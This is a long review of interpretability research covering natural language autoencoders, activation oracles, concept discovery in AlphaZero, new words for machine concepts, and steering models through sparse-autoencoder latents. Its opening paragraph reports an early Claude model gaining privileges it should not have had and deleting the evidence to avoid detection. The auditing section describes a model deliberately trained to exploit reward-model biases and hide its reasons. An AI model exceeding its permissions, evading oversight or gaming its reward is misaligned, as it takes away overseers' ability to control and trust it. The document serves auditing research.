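NLAs have become part of Anthropic's routine audits. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used them during the training of Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. Separately, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained privileges it shouldn't have had and then removed the evidence. The NLA explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

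### An audit with a known answer

Unlike the real audits, the automated auditing benchmark has a known answer. Researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models (the models that score a chatbot's answers during training). They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide its reasons. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew about these biases and was exploiting them.

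Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even those with other interpretability tools. The SAEs found latents for individual biases, but not for the idea that connected them. NLAs didn't help when the agent could search just the pretraining data, where a query for "reward model" quickly found the fictional study. They also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found.

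Another possible explanation for the result is that the verbaliser drew on its own weights instead of the activation. It began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained knowledge of the fictional study. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it matters for the claim that the text translates the activation. Some evidence suggests that the activation did contribute. An NLA trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models, although it started from the same weights and often mentioned individual biases.

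### Activation oracles

An older approach lets the researcher ask a specific question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. The models were trained to answer questions with known answers, perform classification tasks and predict the text around an activation. In one demonstration, a model had learned to get a user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. An oracle reading its activations identified both the game and the word.

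Oracles suit an auditor who already knows what to ask. An NLA needs no question, so it can reveal something nobody suspected, such as the Russian-speaking user. A question can also give away the answer. If an oracle is asked whether the model represents the user as Russian, its answer can come from the wording of the question instead of the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the questions shifted scores by up to 10%, and the oracles produced confident but made-up answers. Starting from an NLA's verbaliser improved the oracles, but first training them to reproduce the tokens before an activation, which is simpler and takes less compute, often worked as well.

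Both methods share a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. The model that reads the activation can reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, so its answer may reveal nothing that a reader of the transcript couldn't work out. Secret words offer a partial test, because the model being studied never writes them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers to twelve models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide the words "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations named the secret word at 14–27% of positions. The verbalisers can't have copied it from the transcript, though they could sometimes have guessed it from the models' hints.

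The same result suggests that an auditor doesn't need a new NLA for every fine-tuned copy of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also found that reconstruction barely got worse after light fine-tuning.

### A text can identify an activation and still mislead

Suppose a verbaliser swapped the words "reward" and "penalty" wherever they occurred, and its reconstructor swapped them back before reading. Every reconstruction would be exactly as accurate as before, but a person would read the opposite of what the original text said. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this for any reversible relabelling $\sigma$ of the possible texts:

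$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV}.$$

The reconstruction score measures only how well the activation can be recovered from the text, so even a perfect score can't guarantee that a person will understand the text correctly. The proof doesn't show whether trained NLAs develop codes that people would misread. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their snippets or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly.

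A verbaliser and its reconstructor can still develop a private code, though. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on certain false words. A reconstructor that had never trained with that verbaliser hardly responded to those words, but it still responded to true claims. The evidence from larger models is mixed. Denamganaï tested the reconstructors of two released NLAs on each other's explanations. Qwen's reconstructor had no advantage on Qwen's explanations, while Gemma's reconstructor had an advantage on Gemma's explanations in one of two tests.

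False statements in the explanations are a more immediate problem than secret codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations often contain invented details, such as the line "Wearing my white jacket" in the explanation of the rabbit poem. An explanation for a text about Korean history might name a source that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The team therefore reads explanations for their themes and looks for independent confirmation.

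On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld argue that claims therefore help reconstruction by being close to the right topic, and that true claims help mainly because they are the closest. If so, training for reconstruction may not remove false claims that are on topic. The experiment deleted only claims about the text, so it did not test claims about the model's reasoning.

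Dingeto tested how much reconstruction depends on individual facts by changing one claim at a time in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims, though the true share could be several times higher because the test isn't very sensitive. Paraphrasing the explanations hardly affected the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it, so most of the score seems to come from the gist.

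The warm start strongly influences what the explanations claim. Denamganaï describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one NLA with implausible explanations and another with ordinary ones. After training, the two NLAs explained nearly the same share of the variance, 0.68 and 0.70. A judge model rated 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's, which had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning. This is the clearest evidence that two NLAs with nearly equal scores can give very different explanations.

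It is less clear whether longer training leads to more false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat in Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that with longer training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, explanations became better at predicting the model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details.

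They reduced the problem with a richer reward, based on the range of activations that a text allows. For example, one text might narrow a number down to $-1$ or $1$, with equal probability. Another might narrow it down to $0$ with probability 3/4, and to $-2$ or $2$ with probability 1/8 each. The best single guess is $0$ in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so the usual reward can't distinguish the two texts.

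For the last 50 rounds of training, Bazzani and Mossing instead added a judge model that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague. The judge can only check claims against the text, so it doesn't directly correct false claims about the model's reasoning.

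### What a reader can and can't learn

Denamganaï tested whether the explanations help a reader reject a false account of a conversation. A judge model received one true description and up to eight altered versions, each with one or two claims changed. To allow for clues in the wording, Denamganaï also gave the judge an explanation from a different conversation and used that score as a floor. The gain is how far the score rises above the floor, as a share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score. With Qwen's explanations, the judge scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, so the gain was $(0.615 - 0.563)/(1 - 0.563)$, or about 12%.

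| What the judge reads | Gain, Qwen2.5-7B | Gain, Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript | 99.7% | 100% |
| The NLA's explanation | 12% | 26% |
| An activation oracle's answer | none released | 19% |

Judges did much better at using the explanations to tell which of several conversations an activation came from. That task needs only the gist, which the reconstruction reward seems to favour. The oracle's result may understate what oracles can do, because the oracle received only the request "Describe this text" and read a layer it wasn't trained on.

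Failing this test isn't a serious problem in itself, since anyone with the transcript could pass it. A second test covered something the transcript doesn't settle. The two models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. A linear probe on the activation partly told these cases apart, scoring 0.72 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. None of the 1,095 explanations mentioned the hint, and judges who read them gained at most 8%.

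Bazzani and Mossing found that scores in their own hint test stopped improving early, and suggested that activations may contain little information about what a model would otherwise have done. The probe shows that the activations in Denamganaï's two models contained some of this information, but the explanations left it out. Denamganaï read the explanations at only one position, so the hint might have appeared in those at other positions.

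Some of the missing detail isn't in the activation. Dingeto found that probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the gist, so no translation of that activation could supply those facts reliably. The information may be at another layer or token. In tests on six secret words, Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on. Giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once improved its results on these words.

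Other information may be in the activation but hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention the trigger of a hidden backdoor, which a model may be unable to state even though other methods can detect it. An NLA also doesn't show the arrangement of representations, such as the circle formed by the weekdays, or the algorithm the model runs.

Explaining every token in a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, because the verbaliser produces about 500 tokens for each activation. Bazzani and Mossing tried explaining averages of neighbouring activations instead. This made it easier to detect passages where the model had invented information, as long as the averaging window was no longer than the passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they mostly appeared in the explanations at the start of the model's reply.

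## Can people learn concepts that a model has and they lack?

Labels on latents and sentences from a natural language autoencoder both use existing words. If no existing word fits a model's concept, people can extract the concept correctly and still have no description of it. The best evidence that people can learn such concepts comes from chess, where four grandmasters got better at finding a superhuman program's moves after studying its solutions to puzzles. It is less clear how well they understood the ideas behind those moves.

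### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its tree search explores how the game might continue. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for directions in the network that could explain why the search prefers one plan to another.

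For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and an inferior line from the same search. They recorded the network's activation after each move, $z_t^+$ in the preferred line and $z_t^-$ in the inferior one, and then looked for a vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

Nobody has to name a concept at any stage of this method. The constraints require the preferred line to score at least as high along $v$ as the inferior one after every move, and the minimisation keeps most of the vector's entries at zero. A vector of zeros also satisfies the constraints as written, so a working version needs an extra condition to exclude it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the team reversed the inequality. They also added inferior lines that branch off later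 in the plan, to rule out vectors that fit by accident.

Most of the resulting vectors were useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept each vector represented. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was then tested on others. Students trained on these positions improved considerably more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

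The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations, $u_i^h$ for the human games and $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's. They then compared how well $k$ directions of each kind could rebuild the concept vector:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\rVert^2.$$

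They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions did better for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of every 1,000 original vectors, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

These percentages don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is foreign to people. The candidates came from positions where two strong versions of the program disagreed, which favours difficult ideas. The first filter favours ideas that a weaker network can learn quickly, so it may have removed the strangest ones. The novelty score compares a vector with the games grandmasters play, but grandmasters may know ideas that they rarely get the chance to use.

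### Teaching by puzzles

The four grandmasters were all current or former holders of a world championship title. Schut and colleagues chose players of this strength because they expected the new concepts to be just beyond what the best humans could work out alone. Each player went through three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. The player studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
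3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The players never saw a name or description for any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Since each player received different concepts, the evidence for any one concept comes from one player's answers to about four puzzles before and four after.

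The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. If 0.12 describes the variation between concepts, it looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts and fell for two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be less than three times its standard error, instead of seven times, which is encouraging but far from conclusive. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

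The experiment also had no human control group. Some of the student networks trained on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions. The players may therefore have learned only to expect counterintuitive solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who already routinely look for unusual moves.

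### What did the grandmasters understand?

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. This is a bad trade by the usual count, nine points for six. But the pawn's advance had weakened Black's king, so the trade left White better, whereas without that advance it would have left White in a lost position.

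In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first, but their score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 after they studied the solutions. Their commentary went beyond copying the quiet move and explained that it stops an enemy knight, protects a pawn and supports the later sacrifice.

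Schut and colleagues suggest that both puzzles involve exploiting weaknesses and improving the placement of pieces for a long-term goal, but they concede that the exact connection isn't obvious. They also mapped how the vector relates to concepts that people had already labelled, and found links to "space" and "recapture", which help to place the concept among familiar ones but don't define it.

If having a concept means being able to state it, recognise it in new cases and reason with it, the puzzles mainly tested recognition. The commentary shows some reasoning about particular positions, but nobody stated the general idea. A grandmaster could have improved without learning the separate concepts, just by caring less about material, which would help with many of AlphaZero's plans. Asking players to sort a mixed pile of puzzles by concept would test this more directly. Whether they learned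 the concepts hardly matters for winning games, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to check a model's reasons before trusting its advice.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent new words for mach

 concepts. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match. For example, when OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that the machine's concept of sentiment probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has found yet.

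A new word also makes a complicated idea easier to use. We could replace "house" with a long description every time, but it would then be hard to build words like "houseboat" and "courthouse". Words that stay in use tend to be general enough to apply often and specific enough to be informative. Hewitt and colleagues see this level of detail as a middle ground between tracing every calculation in a network and only testing its behaviour.

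Hewitt and colleagues largely accept the objection that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough, but they reply that long descriptions are too cumbersome. That is a good argument for abbreviations but a weaker one for the claim in their title. They also accept that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it, so someone still has to teach people what a new word means.

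Their experiments add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only that word's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Every other weight stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. Most of the experiments use the word to teach the model a human concept, such as variety. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Google's open model Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of guessing a randomly chosen target number within 100 tries. A new word for variety made its guesses far more varied.

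In one experiment, Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the best and worst. They then asked Gemma for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, or "extremely not" good. Gemma gave the "extremely" good answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not" good ones 3.2. When asked for a bad answer about tiramisu, Gemma once refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. A person can learn something about the model's standards from this, though the difference in scores is modest.

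### Asking the model what a word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask a model to explain its new words. They trained words for seven simple concepts into Gemma-3-4B, using 2,100 examples for each, and asked the model for synonyms or a longer description. To check an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the original effect it produced:

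$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{training-data score} - \text{ordinary score}}.$$

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
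| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the model's own descriptions worked almost as well as the words, which is striking because the model had never seen a description of these concepts. But the test measures one effect at a time, so a description can pass and still give a person the wrong idea. For example, Gemma described its word for wrong answers as producing incomplete, incoherent text and even random characters, although the training examples were deliberately incorrect answers. That description could still pass, because asking for gibberish would also raise a score for wrongness.

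In the oddest result, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the word for single-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" did shorten its responses, from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median response of a different Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A person can learn this one immediately, however, because only the word is strange and the concept behind it is just brevity, whereas in chess the concept itself was strange.

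The same is true of nearly all the concepts in these experiments, because the researchers chose them in advance. The concept closest to a machine's own was that of answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. The smaller model learned to use a new word for this concept together with words for shorter and more numerical answers, whereas giving it a few examples in the prompt generally failed to convey the concept. The experiments therefore show that researchers can teach a model a concept through a new word, but they don't yet show that people can learn an unfamiliar concept from a model.

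### Solutions that nobody understands

Science may not have anything like a chess puzzle. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Grace Huckins on this problem. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, probably soon. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. He also thinks new tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

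Breaking a solution into smaller pieces would make it easier to check, but the chess study suggests that this may not be enough for understanding. AlphaZero's continuations were already sequences of single moves, each of which a grandmaster understands. The difficulty was seeing why the whole plan was good, and one player called an idea "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution. Scientists also have to explain their methods to colleagues, so they probably wouldn't be satisfied with a skill they couldn't put into words.

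### Are most of a model's concepts familiar after all?

All this matters less if better tools reveal that models mostly use concepts people already have. Some of the best evidence for this view also comes from chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's representations, even though the program had never seen a human game. Language models learn from human text, so one would expect even more overlap there. Cammarata's claim that most neurons are legible also supports this view.

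Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that the gap will widen as machines surpass people, because by definition we don't know how to do what we can't yet do. But better performance doesn't require new concepts. A program could win with familiar ideas by calculating further ahead or weighting them differently. Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, and many of their discoveries seem to be of this kind. AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. It uses familiar concepts, such as material, weak kings and quiet moves, but differs in when and how it combines them.

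In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to 50–65%. They describe the deeper representations as alien. The drop could also mean that the later layers discard information the network no longer needs when it is close to choosing a move, or store it in a form that is harder to read.

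Testing a network for concepts that people have already named can't establish whether it has concepts that people lack, because the test doesn't show what else the network represents when the match is strong, or what it represents instead when the match is weak. Schut and colleagues' search avoids this limitation by starting without named concepts, but it covers only concepts that a single sparse direction can represent and that another network can learn from examples.

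## Can a trained model be changed through its extracted concepts?

Researchers can change a model's behaviour through its latents. In one well-controlled experiment, they made a classifier stop relying on gender and judge people's professions far more accurately. Results elsewhere are weaker. On a broad benchmark, asking the model in plain words worked much better than steering it with latents. Edits also often affect more than researchers intend. None of these experiments shows that anyone has reorganised how a trained model computes its answers.

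### What an edit does to an activation

Most edits change an activation while the model is running. Let $x$ be the activation, $d$ the unit vector in the direction of one latent, and $z$ that latent's value on the current input.

| Operation | New activation |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction | $x + \alpha d$ |
| Fixing the latent's value at $\alpha$ | $x + (\alpha - z)d$ |
| Removing the latent | $x - zd$ |
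| Blocking the direction | $x - (d \cdot x)d$ |

Adding a direction moves every activation by the same amount. Clamping a latent, which means fixing its value, moves each activation by whatever amount brings the latent to the chosen value. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) run the SAE, set aside the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct, overwrite one latent's value, decode the result and add the set-aside part back. Only the change in that latent affects the activation, which gives the formula in the table.

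Ronge and colleagues recount an example in which Anthropic researchers clamped a latent for transit infrastructure in Claude 3 Sonnet at five times its maximum value. When the researchers asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model's answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

Removing a latent and blocking its direction can have different effects. Suppose the direction for "French court ruling" overlaps with the one for "French" by 0.6. On a French recipe, only the "French" latent is active, with a value of 1. Removing the "French court ruling" latent does nothing, because its value is already zero. Blocking its direction subtracts 0.6 times that direction, which reduces the component along "French" from 1 to $1 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.64$. Blocking a direction therefore weakens every concept that overlaps with it. Removing a latent avoids this,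 but it can leave some of the concept behind. For example, the latent for words starting with S is inactive on "short", so removing it would have no effect there.

All four operations affect only the run in which the researcher applies them. The weights stay the same, and Shi and colleagues note that this limits any claim that the model has unlearned something. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit.

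### Removing gender from a classifier

The best evidence for editing through latents comes from SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks and colleagues tested on short biographies. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 87.4% of the time. Its accuracy on the group it handled worst was 24.4%.

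The training labels couldn't correct this, because gender predicted profession perfectly in every example. The researchers used the latents instead:

1. They found the 67 latents that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on the biased data.
2. A person looked at the text that most activated each latent, and at the tokens most affected by removing it, and judged whether the latent was relevant to profession.
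3. They set the 55 irrelevant latents to zero.
4. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still at zero.

They removed a latent that was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", but kept one that was active on "nurse" and "RN".

Shi and colleagues also give results for Gemma 2 2B, where the person removed 43 of 46 latents. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, in percent:

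| | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Same number of random latents removed | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Removing random latents had practically no effect, so the improvement came from the person's choice of latents. In Pythia, the edited classifier's answers matched gender only 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it ignored gender.

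The edit alone was much weaker in Gemma, where accuracy in the worst group was no better than chance. Retraining only the final linear layer, with no new labels, then raised it almost to the level of a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining probably works because the edit removes most of the information about gender, which leaves profession as the easiest cue to learn.

SHIFT depends on units that a person can judge. Raters gave the most influential latents for this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the neurons. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version that used neurons because they couldn't tell which ones to remove. Even when they used the balanced data to choose the neurons, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5% in Pythia and 5.6% in Gemma. Comparing these accuracies with those for latents isn't entirely fair, because they set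 the neurons to their average values and the latents to zero.

Concept bottleneck probing, a simpler method, also did well. It trains a classifier only on how closely an activation matches 20 hand-picked keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The classifier reached 67.7% in Pythia and 86.7% in Gemma. It did better than SHIFT without retraining in Gemma, but worse than SHIFT with retraining in both models.

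SHIFT's success is limited to one dataset, two professions and one misleading cue. The person reading the latents knew the task and could easily see that gender was irrelevant to it. Shi and colleagues also note that nobody compared SHIFT with the obvious alternative, a direction trained to detect gender. But training such a direction requires suspecting gender in advance, whereas a person reading the latents might discover a cue nobody had suspected.

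### Steering compared with a plain request

SHIFT takes information away from a classifier. Steering a chatbot is harder in one respect, because the model has to bring in a new concept and still write a good answer. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for doing this on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The model answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it to include a concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

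$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat the concept endlessly or write a good answer that ignores it.

The benchmark also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The score is the chance that the method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

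| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, uses labelled examples to learn one direction for both steering and detection. Difference in means is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it.

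Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE latents for steering. Prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, but users benefit from that training too, so someone who wants an answer about baseball is better off asking for one.

The table also shows that a method that detects a concept well may not be good at producing it. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but didn't improve steering. A classifier that counted words scored almost as high, at 0.914. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents. With every method, the model became worse at following instructions as the steering strength increased.

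Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor descriptions partly explained the latents' poor results. The descriptions came from Neuronpedia, and many were about single tokens rather than broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen tested better labels, using the tags that people attach to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, filtered out rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, with scores around 0.6, but prompting was still better.

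This reply shows that SAE latents can steer much better than the original benchmark suggested. But it tests the latents with the clearest labels, while Wu and colleagues sampled from the whole list, so it doesn't show how well a typical latent steers. Prompting scores rose too, so the new concepts were probably also easier to work into an answer. Filtering latents by their effect on the output made only a modest difference, which suggests that people can often predict a latent's effect from a good description of what activates it after all. Jørgensen and Hansen still call steering a form of "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for checking descriptions than for running products.

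Choosing the right latent for a prompt is still difficult. Shi and colleagues describe a preliminary test from a 2026 Anthropic update, in which a language model was given groups of three to five similar latents and had to pick the one in each group that would steer a prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it was given only the text that activates each latent. Adding the tokens each latent promotes and its connections to later latents improved the score to 0.355. The test had only ten groups, but the result suggests that descriptions of activating text don't help much in choosing between similar latents.

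### Edits that change too much

The damage from an edit is easiest to see in image generators. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt remains. *SAeUron* (2025) trains an SAE on activations from every step, selects latents that are specific to an unwanted concept, and suppresses them during generation. It finds these latents by comparing each latent's share of all latent activity with and without the concept.

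In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested this method and similar ones on two versions of Stable Diffusion. The latents reliably located objects such as horses, but suppressing those latents often spoiled the picture. Shi and colleagues report that a judge model found visible artifacts in 43.1% to 61% of the edited images, compared with 1% to 2% of images from the unedited models. Weaker edits sometimes left part of the object in the picture.

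The likely cause is that these methods multiply the selected latents by a negative number, although a latent's value is never negative in normal use. If a latent has a value of 3 in an activation of length 10, setting it to −30 moves the activation by 33, more than three times its length. Later layers then receive an input unlike any they have processed before. At medium strength, between 44.7% and 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, depending on the SAE.

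Cassano and colleagues avoided this by using the latents only to detect concepts. They replaced the activation of each patch where the latents detected a horse with one from a horse-free patch of the same image. For SAeUron, this lowered the share of images with artifacts from 57% to 16.3%. As in AxBench, the latents were better at detecting a concept than at controlling it.

Editing a language model can cause less visible damage. Cassano and colleagues report that O'Brien and co-workers edited latents to make language models refuse harmful requests more often. Safety scores improved, but performance on unrelated benchmarks fell, whichever latents the researchers edited.

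A large gain from editing one latent can hide such side effects. In another Anthropic test that Shi and colleagues review, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added harmful intent to the prompts. Suppressing one refusal latent raised it back to 93%. The latent clearly matters for these questions, but the report includes no broad test of what else changed, so nobody knows how selective the edit was.

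Some concepts are so closely connected that an edit can't change one without the other. Lehn-Schiøler and co-workers studied three models trained on EEGs, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. To make an abnormal recording look normal to a model, they fixed a growing share of the latents at their average values in normal recordings. They used probes to measure how quickly signs of disease disappeared compared with other properties, then subtracted the difference they would expect from changing random latents. The edits changed some concepts selectively, but could not change age and disease independently of each other.

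A doctor therefore couldn't use these edits to find out how the model would represent the same patient, at the same age, without the disease. It isn't clear whether this problem comes from the model or the dictionary. The model may represent age and disease along overlapping directions, perhaps because older patients more often have abnormal recordings. Or the dictionary may have blended two directions that are distinct in the model, in which case a better dictionary could separate them.

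### Why edits at several layers interact

A thorough change to a model would probably involve several layers, but the effects of editing each layer don't simply add up. Much of what is in the residual stream at one layer is still there several layers later. Suppose a feature has strength 3 and passes unchanged from layer 6 to layer 12. Subtracting 3 at layer 6 removes it. If a researcher also subtracts 3 at layer 12, because that was the feature's strength there in an unedited run, it ends up at −3. The first edit also gives the SAE at layer 12 an input unlike the activations it was trained on.

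Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measured this interaction by replacing activations with SAE reconstructions at several layers. If $\Delta_S$ is the increase in the model's loss from replacing a set of layers $S$ together, and $\Delta_{\{\ell\}}$ is the increase from replacing layer $\ell$ alone, the interaction is

$$OI(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}.$$

For example, if replacing one layer raises the loss by 0.5, another by 0.4 and both together by 0.6, the interaction is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. Ordinary SAEs in Pythia-1.4B had large negative interactions, especially when few latents were active. One likely reason is that dictionaries for different layers lose much of the same information, so the second replacement removes less new information. In such cases, single-layer tests are a poor guide to the effect of editing several layers together.

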